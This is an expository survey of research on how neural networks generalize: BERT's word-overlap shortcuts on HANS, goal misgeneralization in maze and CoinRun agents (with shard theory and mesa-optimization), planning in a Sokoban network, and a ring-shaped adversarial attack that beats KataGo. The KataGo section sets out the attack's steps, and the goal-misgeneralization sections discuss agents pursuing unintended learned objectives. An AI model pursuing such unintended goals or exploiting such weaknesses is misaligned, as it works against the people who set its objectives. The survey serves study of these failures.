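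McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On new MNLI examples, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

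The copies performed very differently on HANS. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on swapped subjects and objects, with an average of 19%, and from 4% to 76% on pairs such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager". Every copy did badly on some types of sentence. For example, none got more than 4% right when the premise was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers".

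Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that some of these differences are visible in the geometry of the weights. A network's weights form a long list of numbers, so one can blend copies A and B by taking a weighted average of their lists:

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line from B to A. At each point, the researchers measured the blend's error, or loss L, on ordinary MNLI examples. The barrier between the copies is the largest value along the path of

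L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

If there is almost no barrier, both copies lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights with low loss. Juneja and colleagues measured the distance between two copies by the highest barrier on any section of the path between them, and used these distances to sort the 100 copies into two clusters. Paths within a cluster tended to have low loss, while paths between clusters crossed higher barriers.

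The 12 copies in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6% on the word-overlap pairs where the heuristic fails, compared with 30.1% for the larger cluster. Their MNLI averages were much closer, at 83.9% for the smaller cluster and 84.4% for the larger. But copies that did well where the constituent heuristic fails tended to be in the smaller cluster. Juneja and colleagues interpret the smaller cluster as treating sentences as unordered bags of words, and the larger as more sensitive to phrase structure, which makes it more prone to a heuristic about phrases.

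More training may not move a copy to the other cluster. In a similar experiment on detecting duplicate questions, copies near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger cluster, but those deep inside the smaller one stayed there. The pattern may not be general, since RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but had more pretraining, did better on word-overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters.

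Random seeds matter in other networks too. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when transformers learned to add numbers longer than those in training, runs split into successes and failures, so the average described neither group well. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models became more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. Networks that behave similarly can also be laid out differently. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of the very small model Pythia-14M learned to interpret ambiguous words in similar ways, but their key attention heads were in different layers.

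### Subnetworks of a single copy

A single copy of BERT can also contain parts that generalize differently. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI for five passes, compared with three for the 100 copies. Its MNLI accuracy levelled off early, but its accuracy on the difficult HANS pairs began to rise much later. By the end of training, it got 86.7% of subject-object swaps right and 33.0% of pairs like "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

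The researchers then searched for subnetworks that behave like the full model:

1. Give each attention head and MLP layer a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the component and 0 replaces its output with its average.
2. Freeze the model's weights and train only the mask values, so that the predictions stay close to the full model's while the mask approaches a target size.
3. Round each mask value to 0 or 1.
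4. Repeat with different random seeds, 12 in all.

With a target of removing half the components, all 12 subnetworks scored within 3% of the full model on MNLI, but their scores on the "if" pairs ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. They also differed in which kind of pair they handled better. One got 41.4% of the subject-object swaps and 18.0% of the "if" pairs right, while another got 19.5% of the swaps and 50.2% of the "if" pairs right.

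When the researchers removed 70% of the components, MNLI accuracy was still 74–76%, but accuracy on almost every difficult type of HANS pair was close to zero. A developer who shrinks a model this way and checks only its ordinary test score could therefore remove most of the model's ability to generalize without noticing.

### Competing subnetworks or a heuristic core

One possible explanation is that BERT contains separate subnetworks for the shortcut and for a more general method, and that the general one comes to determine the model's predictions during training. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, observed something like this in a small network that showed grokking. Its input was 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of three of them. At first the network relied on a large share of its 1,000 neurons to fit the training examples.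 When it began to generalize, the weights of a few neurons grew rapidly while most others shrank. In five runs, six or eight neurons were eventually enough to reproduce the network's predictions.

Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence that BERT does not work this way. The shortcut and the general method used mostly the same components, and the model needed more components, not fewer, once it relied on the general method.

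Nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in every subnetwork, including those that didn't generalize at all. They also appeared in subnetworks of the model from just before it started to generalize. To see how many components the model needed, the researchers looked for the smallest subnetwork with accuracy within 3% of the full model's. Its size hardly changed during training for MNLI, but rose steeply for the difficult HANS pairs as the model learned to handle them.

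Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them mostly connect words that appear in both sentences, and several others attend to a neighbouring word or to the marker between sentences. In this account, BERT first learns simple features such as word overlap and later adds heads that use these features in more sophisticated ways.

The shared heads are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If 12 subnetworks each kept a random 30% of the heads, the expected number of heads common to all of them would be

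144 × 0.3¹² ≈ 0.00008.

But the subnetworks weren't random, because the search always tried to preserve the same model's predictions. Any head that was important for MNLI was therefore likely to survive every time. The size measurements have a similar weakness, because a search for subnetworks that match the model's predictions on familiar sentences could miss a small one that generalizes. A better test is to remove the core heads from the full model.

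### Removing the core heads

Removing the core heads made the model worse on HANS in most cases. If those heads only carried out the shortcut, removing them should have made it better. The table shows accuracy in percent on MNLI and on four types of difficult HANS pair.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
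| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Three core heads from layers 2–4 | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 20.1 | 4.7 |

Removing three heads reduced accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, but MNLI accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points. This is plausibly because the shortcut and the general method both depend on matching words across the two sentences. The model must connect each word in the hypothesis with the same word in the premise before it can detect that the doctor and the president have changed roles.

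Removing the three heads one at a time reduced accuracy on swaps by 16.4, 18.1 and 41.3 points, which add up to 75.8. Removing them together reduced it by 83.1. Bhaskar and colleagues take the larger combined drop as a sign that heads outside the core depend on those inside it. Redundancy could also explain it, if the three heads do similar work and the remaining ones partly compensate when one is removed.

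The model without these three heads still labelled about 96% of the swapped pairs as entailment, so these heads can't be the only source of the shortcut. The experiment is better evidence that general behaviour depends on the core heads than that the shortcut is in them. Some core heads behave more like pure shortcut heads. For example, removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on the "if" pairs by 8.1 points and lowered it on MNLI by 1.8 points.

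The main findings also held for RoBERTa, though removing single heads did less damage. The largest drop was from 93.2% to 73.9% on the prepositional-phrase pairs. The results for GPT-2 were less clear. It got 47.4% of the "if" pairs right, and removing shared heads changed this to between 34.5% and 57.6%, depending on which heads were removed. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may also have heuristics that favour "contradiction". They warn that models with 7 billion or more parameters may learn to generalize differently.

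### When deleting a shortcut can work

Deleting a shortcut can also help. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, studied models that used actors' names to judge whether film reviews were positive. They found attention heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off selected heads reduced the names' influence. The name shortcut is probably easier to remove without damaging anything useful, because an actor's name is mostly irrelevant to the reviewer's opinion, whereas matching words is part of any good method for comparing sentences.

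The outcome may also depend on how far training has gone. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. In 90% of the training examples, the largest number alone gave the right answer. It gives the wrong answer for 3, 8, 12, 5 and 1, because 12 is even but the sum, 29, is odd.

Networks with one layer and one head never got beyond this shortcut in 30 runs. Of the networks with two layers and two heads per layer, 23 out of 30 at some point correctly classified every test example on which the shortcut fails. They learned the shortcut first. By the time they generalized, nearly all their heads contributed both to examples where the shortcut works and to examples where it fails. As with the heuristic core, there were no separate subnetworks for the two methods. However, the heads seem to have changed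 their function, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues propose that BERT's core heads kept theirs and other heads built on it.

Chou and Hoang switched off attention altogether in a version where the first number was the shortcut. On the examples where the shortcut fails, accuracy rose by an average of 42 percentage points in the one-layer networks that relied on the shortcut and fell by an average of 28 points in the two-layer ones that had generalized, with large differences between runs. Removing the shortcut doesn't supply a better method, though. A network that consistently follows the shortcut gets almost all of these examples wrong, so a gain of 42 points brings it only to about the level of guessing.

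A shortcut can also be too spread out to remove cleanly. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy, 2025) found that shortcuts in image classifiers were distributed throughout the network. Early layers mostly encoded the misleading features, while later layers mostly lost the useful ones.

Changing the training instead has worked only partly for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for shortcuts and then trains against them. The method raised average accuracy on the difficult word-overlap pairs from 9.5% to 54.3%, but with a standard deviation of 19 points across three seeds. In a comparison in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), the method that did best on HANS required knowing the shortcut in advance. It scored 69.8% overall, but only 38.7% on the hardest of the six categories.

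### Newer models

The shortcut also appears in models more than 50 times the size of BERT. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples. The models scored 92–93% on new MNLI examples and over 99% on the HANS pairs where the heuristics work. On the HANS pairs where the heuristics fail, Llama scored 39.2% and Qwen 45.1%, both below chance. The MNLI scores aren't comparable with BERT's because Gao and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label.

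The researchers also trained the model with a written description of the shortcut, rewarding the right answer less when the prompt included an instruction to rely on word overlap. This raised the scores on the difficult pairs to 47.5% and 50.3%, still about what guessing would achieve.

Gao and colleagues measured only the two models' answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether either model has anything like BERT's heuristic core. Both models date from 2024, and the experiment doesn't show how the much stronger models of 2025 and 2026 would do. Fine-tuning on so few examples may also have encouraged the shortcut, and a model that answers the same questions without fine-tuning might not use it.

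## A maze-running agent and the goals it pursues in new mazes

BERT's word-overlap shortcut leads to wrong labels. A network that controls an agent, such as a video game character, can fail differently: it can still move skilfully but head for the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, known as goal misgeneralization. The paper distinguishes it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

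The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards certain outcomes and adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to those outcomes more likely.

### Cheese in the corner

In one experiment, a simulated mouse ran through randomly generated mazes and received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the top-right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and ran to the corner. Training on 100,000 different mazes had made it good at mazes in general, but none of them showed which goal was intended.

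The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in that corner, from 1 to 16 maze squares on a side. Agents trained with larger regions more often found cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But the corner still influenced the agents unless the region was quite large, even though going there no longer guaranteed a reward.

In a variant, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, and the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. Seeking yellow objects and seeking lines fit the training data equally well, so the preference for colour over shape must come from the network and the way it learns.

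"Goal" is a description of behaviour here. Langosco and colleagues make it precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ. One treats it as the path of an agent pursuing some reward, and the other as the path of a device that follows fixed responses to what is in front of it. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward, but on average

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

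They tried this on artificial paths through a small grid. Paths to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths that wandered randomly but followed a memorized route whenever they met it. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the network trained with a 5 × 5 cheese region. This network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, that records where in the image a pattern occurs. The network takes the whole maze as input and has no memory of earlier moves.

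The researchers collected 5,239 mazes in which the cheese was outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner split at a "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest, it usually headed for the top right but occasionally ended up elsewhere. Networks trained with 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 training regions never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

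Three distances helped predict what the mouse would do:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when these distances were short. A statistical model using all three was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. Dropping either of the others lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, partly because the two are strongly correlated and the model can use one in place of the other. One example gives stronger evidence that the number of steps matters. When the walk to the cheese was longer but the straight-line distances were the same, the mouse became far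 less likely to head for it.

About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels out of 128 that were active at the location of the cheese. They tested these channels with activation patching, replacing their activations with those from another maze. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, with a little other information.

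The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one of these channels, number 55, to a large positive value. The network has 32,768 activations at that point, but changing this one often made the mouse run to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

Steering the agent by editing activations worked best for targets near the route to the top-right corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier forum post on the same project, gave rough estimates of a 50% success rate for steering to the top left and 14% for the bottom right, using about 11 edited activations. The later paper measured the typical probability of each correct step along the direct path to a target. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels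 edited. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

### Separate goals or separate information

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese and head for the top right. Adding a similar "top-right vector" attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to go there. The researchers could therefore suppress cheese-seeking and leave corner-seeking intact, but not the reverse. This single dissociation is weak evidence that the two tendencies belong to separate modules.

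One reader of the forum post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only encode where the cheese is. The researchers replied that any motivation must consist of simple mechanical parts, and that different cheese channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. The objection is still a good one, because editing a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board changes its moves but not the rules it follows, and moving the cheese signal may likewise change where the mouse heads without changing its goal.

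*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a July 2023 post, examined the last convolutional layer, closer to the network's output, and found channels that each push the mouse in a particular direction. High activity in channel 121, for example, pushes it up. When the cheese was in the training region, up was almost always towards the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of cases where the channel was highly active, but usually didn't find the cheese.

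Setting channel 121 to zero raised the success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The post's hypothesis is that many such components each make a particular move more likely and the final layers add up their effects, which would make the network a bag of heuristics. The experiment supports this hypothesis for one channel, in mazes chosen because going up is rarely useful there.

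### Shard theory

In *Shard Theory*, a series of forum posts, Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) had already proposed that reinforcement produces many drives instead of one overall goal. Each of these drives, called a shard, influences decisions in some contexts and not others. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, gives the example of seeing a friend smile, which triggers a reward in the brain. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend, so they have more influence in similar situations.

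In an unfamiliar situation, each shard should be active to the extent that the situation resembles those in which it led to rewards. The mouse had only found cheese near the top-right corner, so its cheese-seeking should be strongest when the cheese is near that corner. The statistics match this prediction. Turner and colleagues also predicted before the project that the straight-line distance to the cheese would matter even after allowing for the number of steps. This advance prediction counts in the theory's favour, but the evidence for the effect is the weakest of the three.

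ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compares shard theory with research on human learning and argues that it neglects top-down influences, which may make learned values less tied to particular contexts. The theory is also hard to refute. Turner and colleagues expected the mouse to have two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. When it did something else in a maze, they at first dismissed this as an exception, but they later concluded that its goals were richer than these two. If a researcher can add another shard whenever the agent does something odd, the theory fits almost any behaviour, much as almost anything can be broken down into heuristics.

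### The case for a single objective

On the rival view, training favours agents with one coherent objective, because an agent that consistently pursues something closely tied to reward will earn more reward than one with competing drives. A strong form of this idea is mesa-optimization, in which a network learns a search process with its own objective. If that objective differs from the intended one, a capable agent would consistently pursue the learned objective in new situations. Langosco and colleagues discuss this possibility but stress that their experiments don't demonstrate it.

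One comment under the forum post argues that the maze network is evidence against this view. If the network's only goal were the cheese, it would go there every time. Its only goal can't be the corner either, because the cheese was usually elsewhere in the 5 × 5 region, where stopping at the corner would have earned nothing. Ruling out these two simple goals doesn't show that training failed to select for reward, since running to the top-right region and then to any cheese nearby earns nearly full reward in training. Another commenter doubted that anyone held the view being criticised, in which reward decides everything and the network's built-in tendencies only break ties.

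A single objective can also involve trade-offs. An agent might value both the cheese and the corner, discount each by the time needed to reach it, and so sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. However, its choice should depend on the number of steps, not on the straight-line distance to the cheese. Much of the disagreement about this network therefore depends on the effect of straight-line distance, which is the hardest effect to establish. A more complicated objective could include straight-line distance too, but then it would be as hard to refute as an unlimited set of shards.

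Another of the 2021 experiments gives better evidence against a single internal objective. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs to the right past obstacles to reach a coin, which in training was always next to a wall at the end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Its network had two outputs: an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and helped train the actor. The critic's estimate was highest next to the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor's moves therefore didn't match the critic's estimates, even though the two outputs shared most of their layers.

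### From mazes to larger models

The maze experiments show that a correct reward and a wide variety of training levels don't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. According to *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis, the maze work also led to the discovery that adding vectors to activations can steer language models.

The structure inside the maze network may be less general. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a smaller network trained on a similar game, in which an agent collects blue, green and red keys to open locks before it reaches a gem. This network used the same channels for all four targets, at different levels of activity, rather than separate channels for each. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer changed the agent's usual first choice from the blue key to the green one, which it then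 took first 94% of the time. If dedicated channels don't appear in a network trained on a similar game, there is little reason to expect them in a language model.

A small network may also be a poor test of the single-objective view. The maze network has no memory, and its convolutional layers pass information only a short distance at a time, so it would struggle to search a whole maze for the best route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban does learn to plan. Large language models also learn from text that describes goals, and users can tell them what to aim for. Shard-like behaviour in the maze is therefore weak evidence about what a much more capable agent would do.

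### Whether varied training removes the failure

The obvious remedy is to include training levels in which the two goals require different behaviour. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

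Other kinds of variety don't help much. The agent in the key-and-gem game trained on an unlimited supply of mazes. In a test maze without locks, where it could go straight to the gem, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. The agent had needed the blue key in every training maze that contained one.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured what share of training levels must distinguish the intended goal from the misleading one for an agent to learn the intended goal. With ordinary training on random levels in a cheese maze like the 2021 one, goal misgeneralization persisted until about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. When the misleading cue was a dish under the cheese, separating the dish from the cheese in 1% of levels was enough to prevent it.

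The proposed explanation is that rare levels contribute little to the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the intended goal from reaching the corner, an agent that always runs to the corner loses at most α on average. If training only gets within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this agent.

Their alternative is to choose training levels by regret, which for an agent π on a level θ is

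regret(π, θ) = best possible score on θ − score of π on θ.

A program looks for levels with high regret and trains the agent on them more often. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so those levels become more common until the agent learns to handle them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

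Real training methods only approximate this. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods avoided the failure when the goals differed in 1% of levels. The most advanced method, which also edits levels to create similar ones, was robust in all three games when the researchers gave it the true best score for each level, even if the goals differed in only one level in 100,000.

Usually nobody knows the best possible score, so the program must estimate it from the agent's own best attempts. In a game where the agent used keys to open chests, relying on this estimate made the same method worse than ordinary random training. The important levels had few chests, so the agent rarely did well by chance, and the program underestimated how much better the agent could do.

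The approach also needs a source of levels that separate the goals, and a reward that is correct on those levels. The methods failed when no such level appeared in training and their edits could not create one. Both conditions are easy to meet in a maze generator but much harder to meet for an agent in the real world, where unusual situations are hard to simulate and are also where the reward is most likely to be wrong.

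## Game-playing networks in unfamiliar positions: Sokoban and Go

The maze network was probably too limited to plan a whole route, but some game-playing networks do look ahead. A small network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban learned to plan without a built-in planner, and it can solve some levels much larger than those it trained on. The Go program KataGo searches through thousands of possible continuations and plays far better than any human. Yet it loses to an otherwise weak opponent that lures it into building a ring-shaped group of stones.

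### A Sokoban network that learned to plan

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network by reinforcement learning on 900,000 levels. Each level had four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid whose outer squares were walls. The network lost 0.1 points for every move, gained 1 point for putting a box on a target, and gained 10 for solving the level. After training, it solved 99.3% of new levels of the same kind and 76.6% of a harder set.

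The network has convolutional layers, like the maze network, but it is also recurrent, so it keeps its internal state from one move to the next. Its three layers run three times before each move. It has no built-in game simulator or search procedure. Guez and colleagues introduced this design in 2019 and found that it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. In the newer network, six extra steps of computation raised the success rate by 4.7%.

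The network also learned to gain time by sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its score. When Taufeeque and colleagues made it wait six steps at the start, about 75% of these early circles disappeared.

### How the network builds a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside another network of the same design. For each square, they trained a linear probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it. The predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The researchers then built levels where a box could take a short or a long route, and edited the network's state to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent solve the level by the long route 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random edits.

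Taufeeque and colleagues could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead in their own network. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a 2025 follow-up, shows that individual channels store this plan. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold parts of the plan. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step lowered the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing it in the other 37 lowered the rate by 10.5%.

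According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the network builds the plan as follows:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets activate short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other filters, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, lengthen these pieces by one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.
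3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these values back along the path, which erases the dead end and lets another path grow.
4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the more active one suppresses the other.

In one level, the path that the network was extending backwards from the target went up, turned right and hit a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall until the path took a different turn. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. Across 512 levels, making the same change in channels that hold the distant part of a plan prevented backtracking in 85% of cases, compared with 49% in channels for the next few moves.

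This is close to a unified algorithm because convolution applies the same filters to every square, whereas many of Othello-GPT's rules are tied to particular squares. The researchers found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks trained from different random weights.

The network usually chooses the shortest path, but nothing in the plan seems to measure length. It normally picks shorter paths because they connect first. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two unfinished paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, that each needed two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one.

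Researchers dispute whether this counts as search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network computes and compares values for complete plans, though they had low confidence in this result. The 2025 paper argues that the strength of a path acts as a rough value, and presents the network as an example of mesa-optimization. There is good evidence that the network compares partial paths, but weaker evidence that it has an objective of its own, because its preference for short paths comes from how quickly paths grow.

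### Larger levels and extra boxes

The convolutional layers can process a grid of any size, but the final part of the network, which picks the move, only accepts a 10 × 10 grid. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced that part with a simpler readout, which picked the same move as the original 77.9% of the time on the harder set of ordinary-sized levels.

They tested this version on levels from a public collection. It solved 45% of the 486 levels that fit within the original grid, 19% of the 203 that were larger in one direction, and 13% of the 484 that were larger in both. These figures probably understate how well the planning extends to larger levels, since the readout makes mistakes and many of the levels are hard for people too. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of the training levels. Bush and colleagues also give examples of their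 network forming plans when a level has extra boxes or when walls appear and disappear.

To separate the effect of distance from that of difficulty, the researchers also built simpler levels, in which the agent has to push boxes along a long zig-zag corridor but needs no clever moves. The network solved these levels up to a size of 15 × 15 and failed from 16 × 16 onwards, however much time it had.

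The later analysis found the reason. The plan's activity fades as the path gets longer, and on large levels it dies out after about 10–15 squares. As a simplified illustration, suppose each square passes on 80% of the signal. After 20 squares, only

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01

of it remains. If the weights that pass it on are 1.2 times as large, each square passes on 96%, and 44% of the signal is left after 20 squares. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2, the network solved zig-zags up to 25 × 25 without any new training.

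Even with this repair, the signal fades on much larger levels. If the weights are too large, the plan can get stuck on a wrong path while activity elsewhere changes chaotically. In the illustration, a factor of 1.4 would make the signal grow by 12% per square.

The network also fails in ways unrelated to level size. In one medium-difficulty level of ordinary size, it keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, pushing one off to make room for the other. In another level, it succeeds with up to 16 extra steps of computation but fails with 32 or more. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also make it choose a worse plan for no obvious reason. The researchers can't yet explain how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

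### Look-ahead in a chess network

There is also evidence that the network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues tested it on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering later moves. Patching activations at the squares of future moves in the correct line of play had unusually large effects on the network's output, and removing a single attention link between squares made the correct first move much less likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds the solution in its middle layers and then drops it. The paper attributes this to learned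 preferences that override the look-ahead. If that is right, finding a look-ahead mechanism isn't enough to predict the network's moves, even on puzzles that the mechanism solves.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Touching stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling all its liberties.

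KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. Search per move is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions explored.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary, a program designed only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but couldn't see the network's weights. The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. After the researchers blocked that method, a second adversary found the ring attack, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

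The adversary first sacrifices a small group in one part of the board. It then gets KataGo to build a connected ring of stones around that group. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the adversary captures the ring, often until the last move. In one game, even a player with only a few months' experience might have found a move to save the ring.

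Human amateurs beat the adversary easily, but it won all 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It also won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The same researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

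More search helps KataGo, but surprisingly little. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how many moves pass between the point where the group can no longer be saved and its capture. During training, the adversary began to beat versions of KataGo with more search when it learned to set its traps earlier. A search program that relies on the network to choose which moves to explore may then miss the danger until the group can no longer be saved.

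### Activity inside KataGo on ring-shaped groups

To find out where KataGo goes wrong, Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair had a complete ring of stones. In the other, they had changed or moved a stone or two to break the ring, without changing the best move or which groups could survive. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

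Two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 differed across the whole board between the two positions. The same channels differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions. When the ring was already broken in both positions, the channels showed no unusual difference, so they seem to respond to the ring itself.

However, the researchers only compared activations and didn't edit these channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved. The original and retrained networks also begin to differ in earlier layers, especially around layers 21 and 22. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that the problem may start earlier and only be most visible at layer 26.

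The cause remains a conjecture. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the convolutional network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe. Such a rule could, for example, pass information about liberties from each stone to its neighbours. This would work for most groups, but in a ring the information could travel back to where it started. The network might then count the same liberties more than once and treat a group in danger as safe.

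*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether convolution caused the weakness to ring attacks. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which attention can connect distant parts of the board directly. A ring attack adapted to this program beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, but a transformer could still learn a local rule if its training contained few rings.

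Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining explanation. Ring-shaped groups are normally very rare, and a program that plays only against itself has an opponent with the same weakness, which is unlikely to exploit the mistake. They haven't tested this by training an equally strong program another way.

### Three defences

One defence is to train KataGo on ring positions. Wu began starting about 0.08% of its training games from them in December 2022, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

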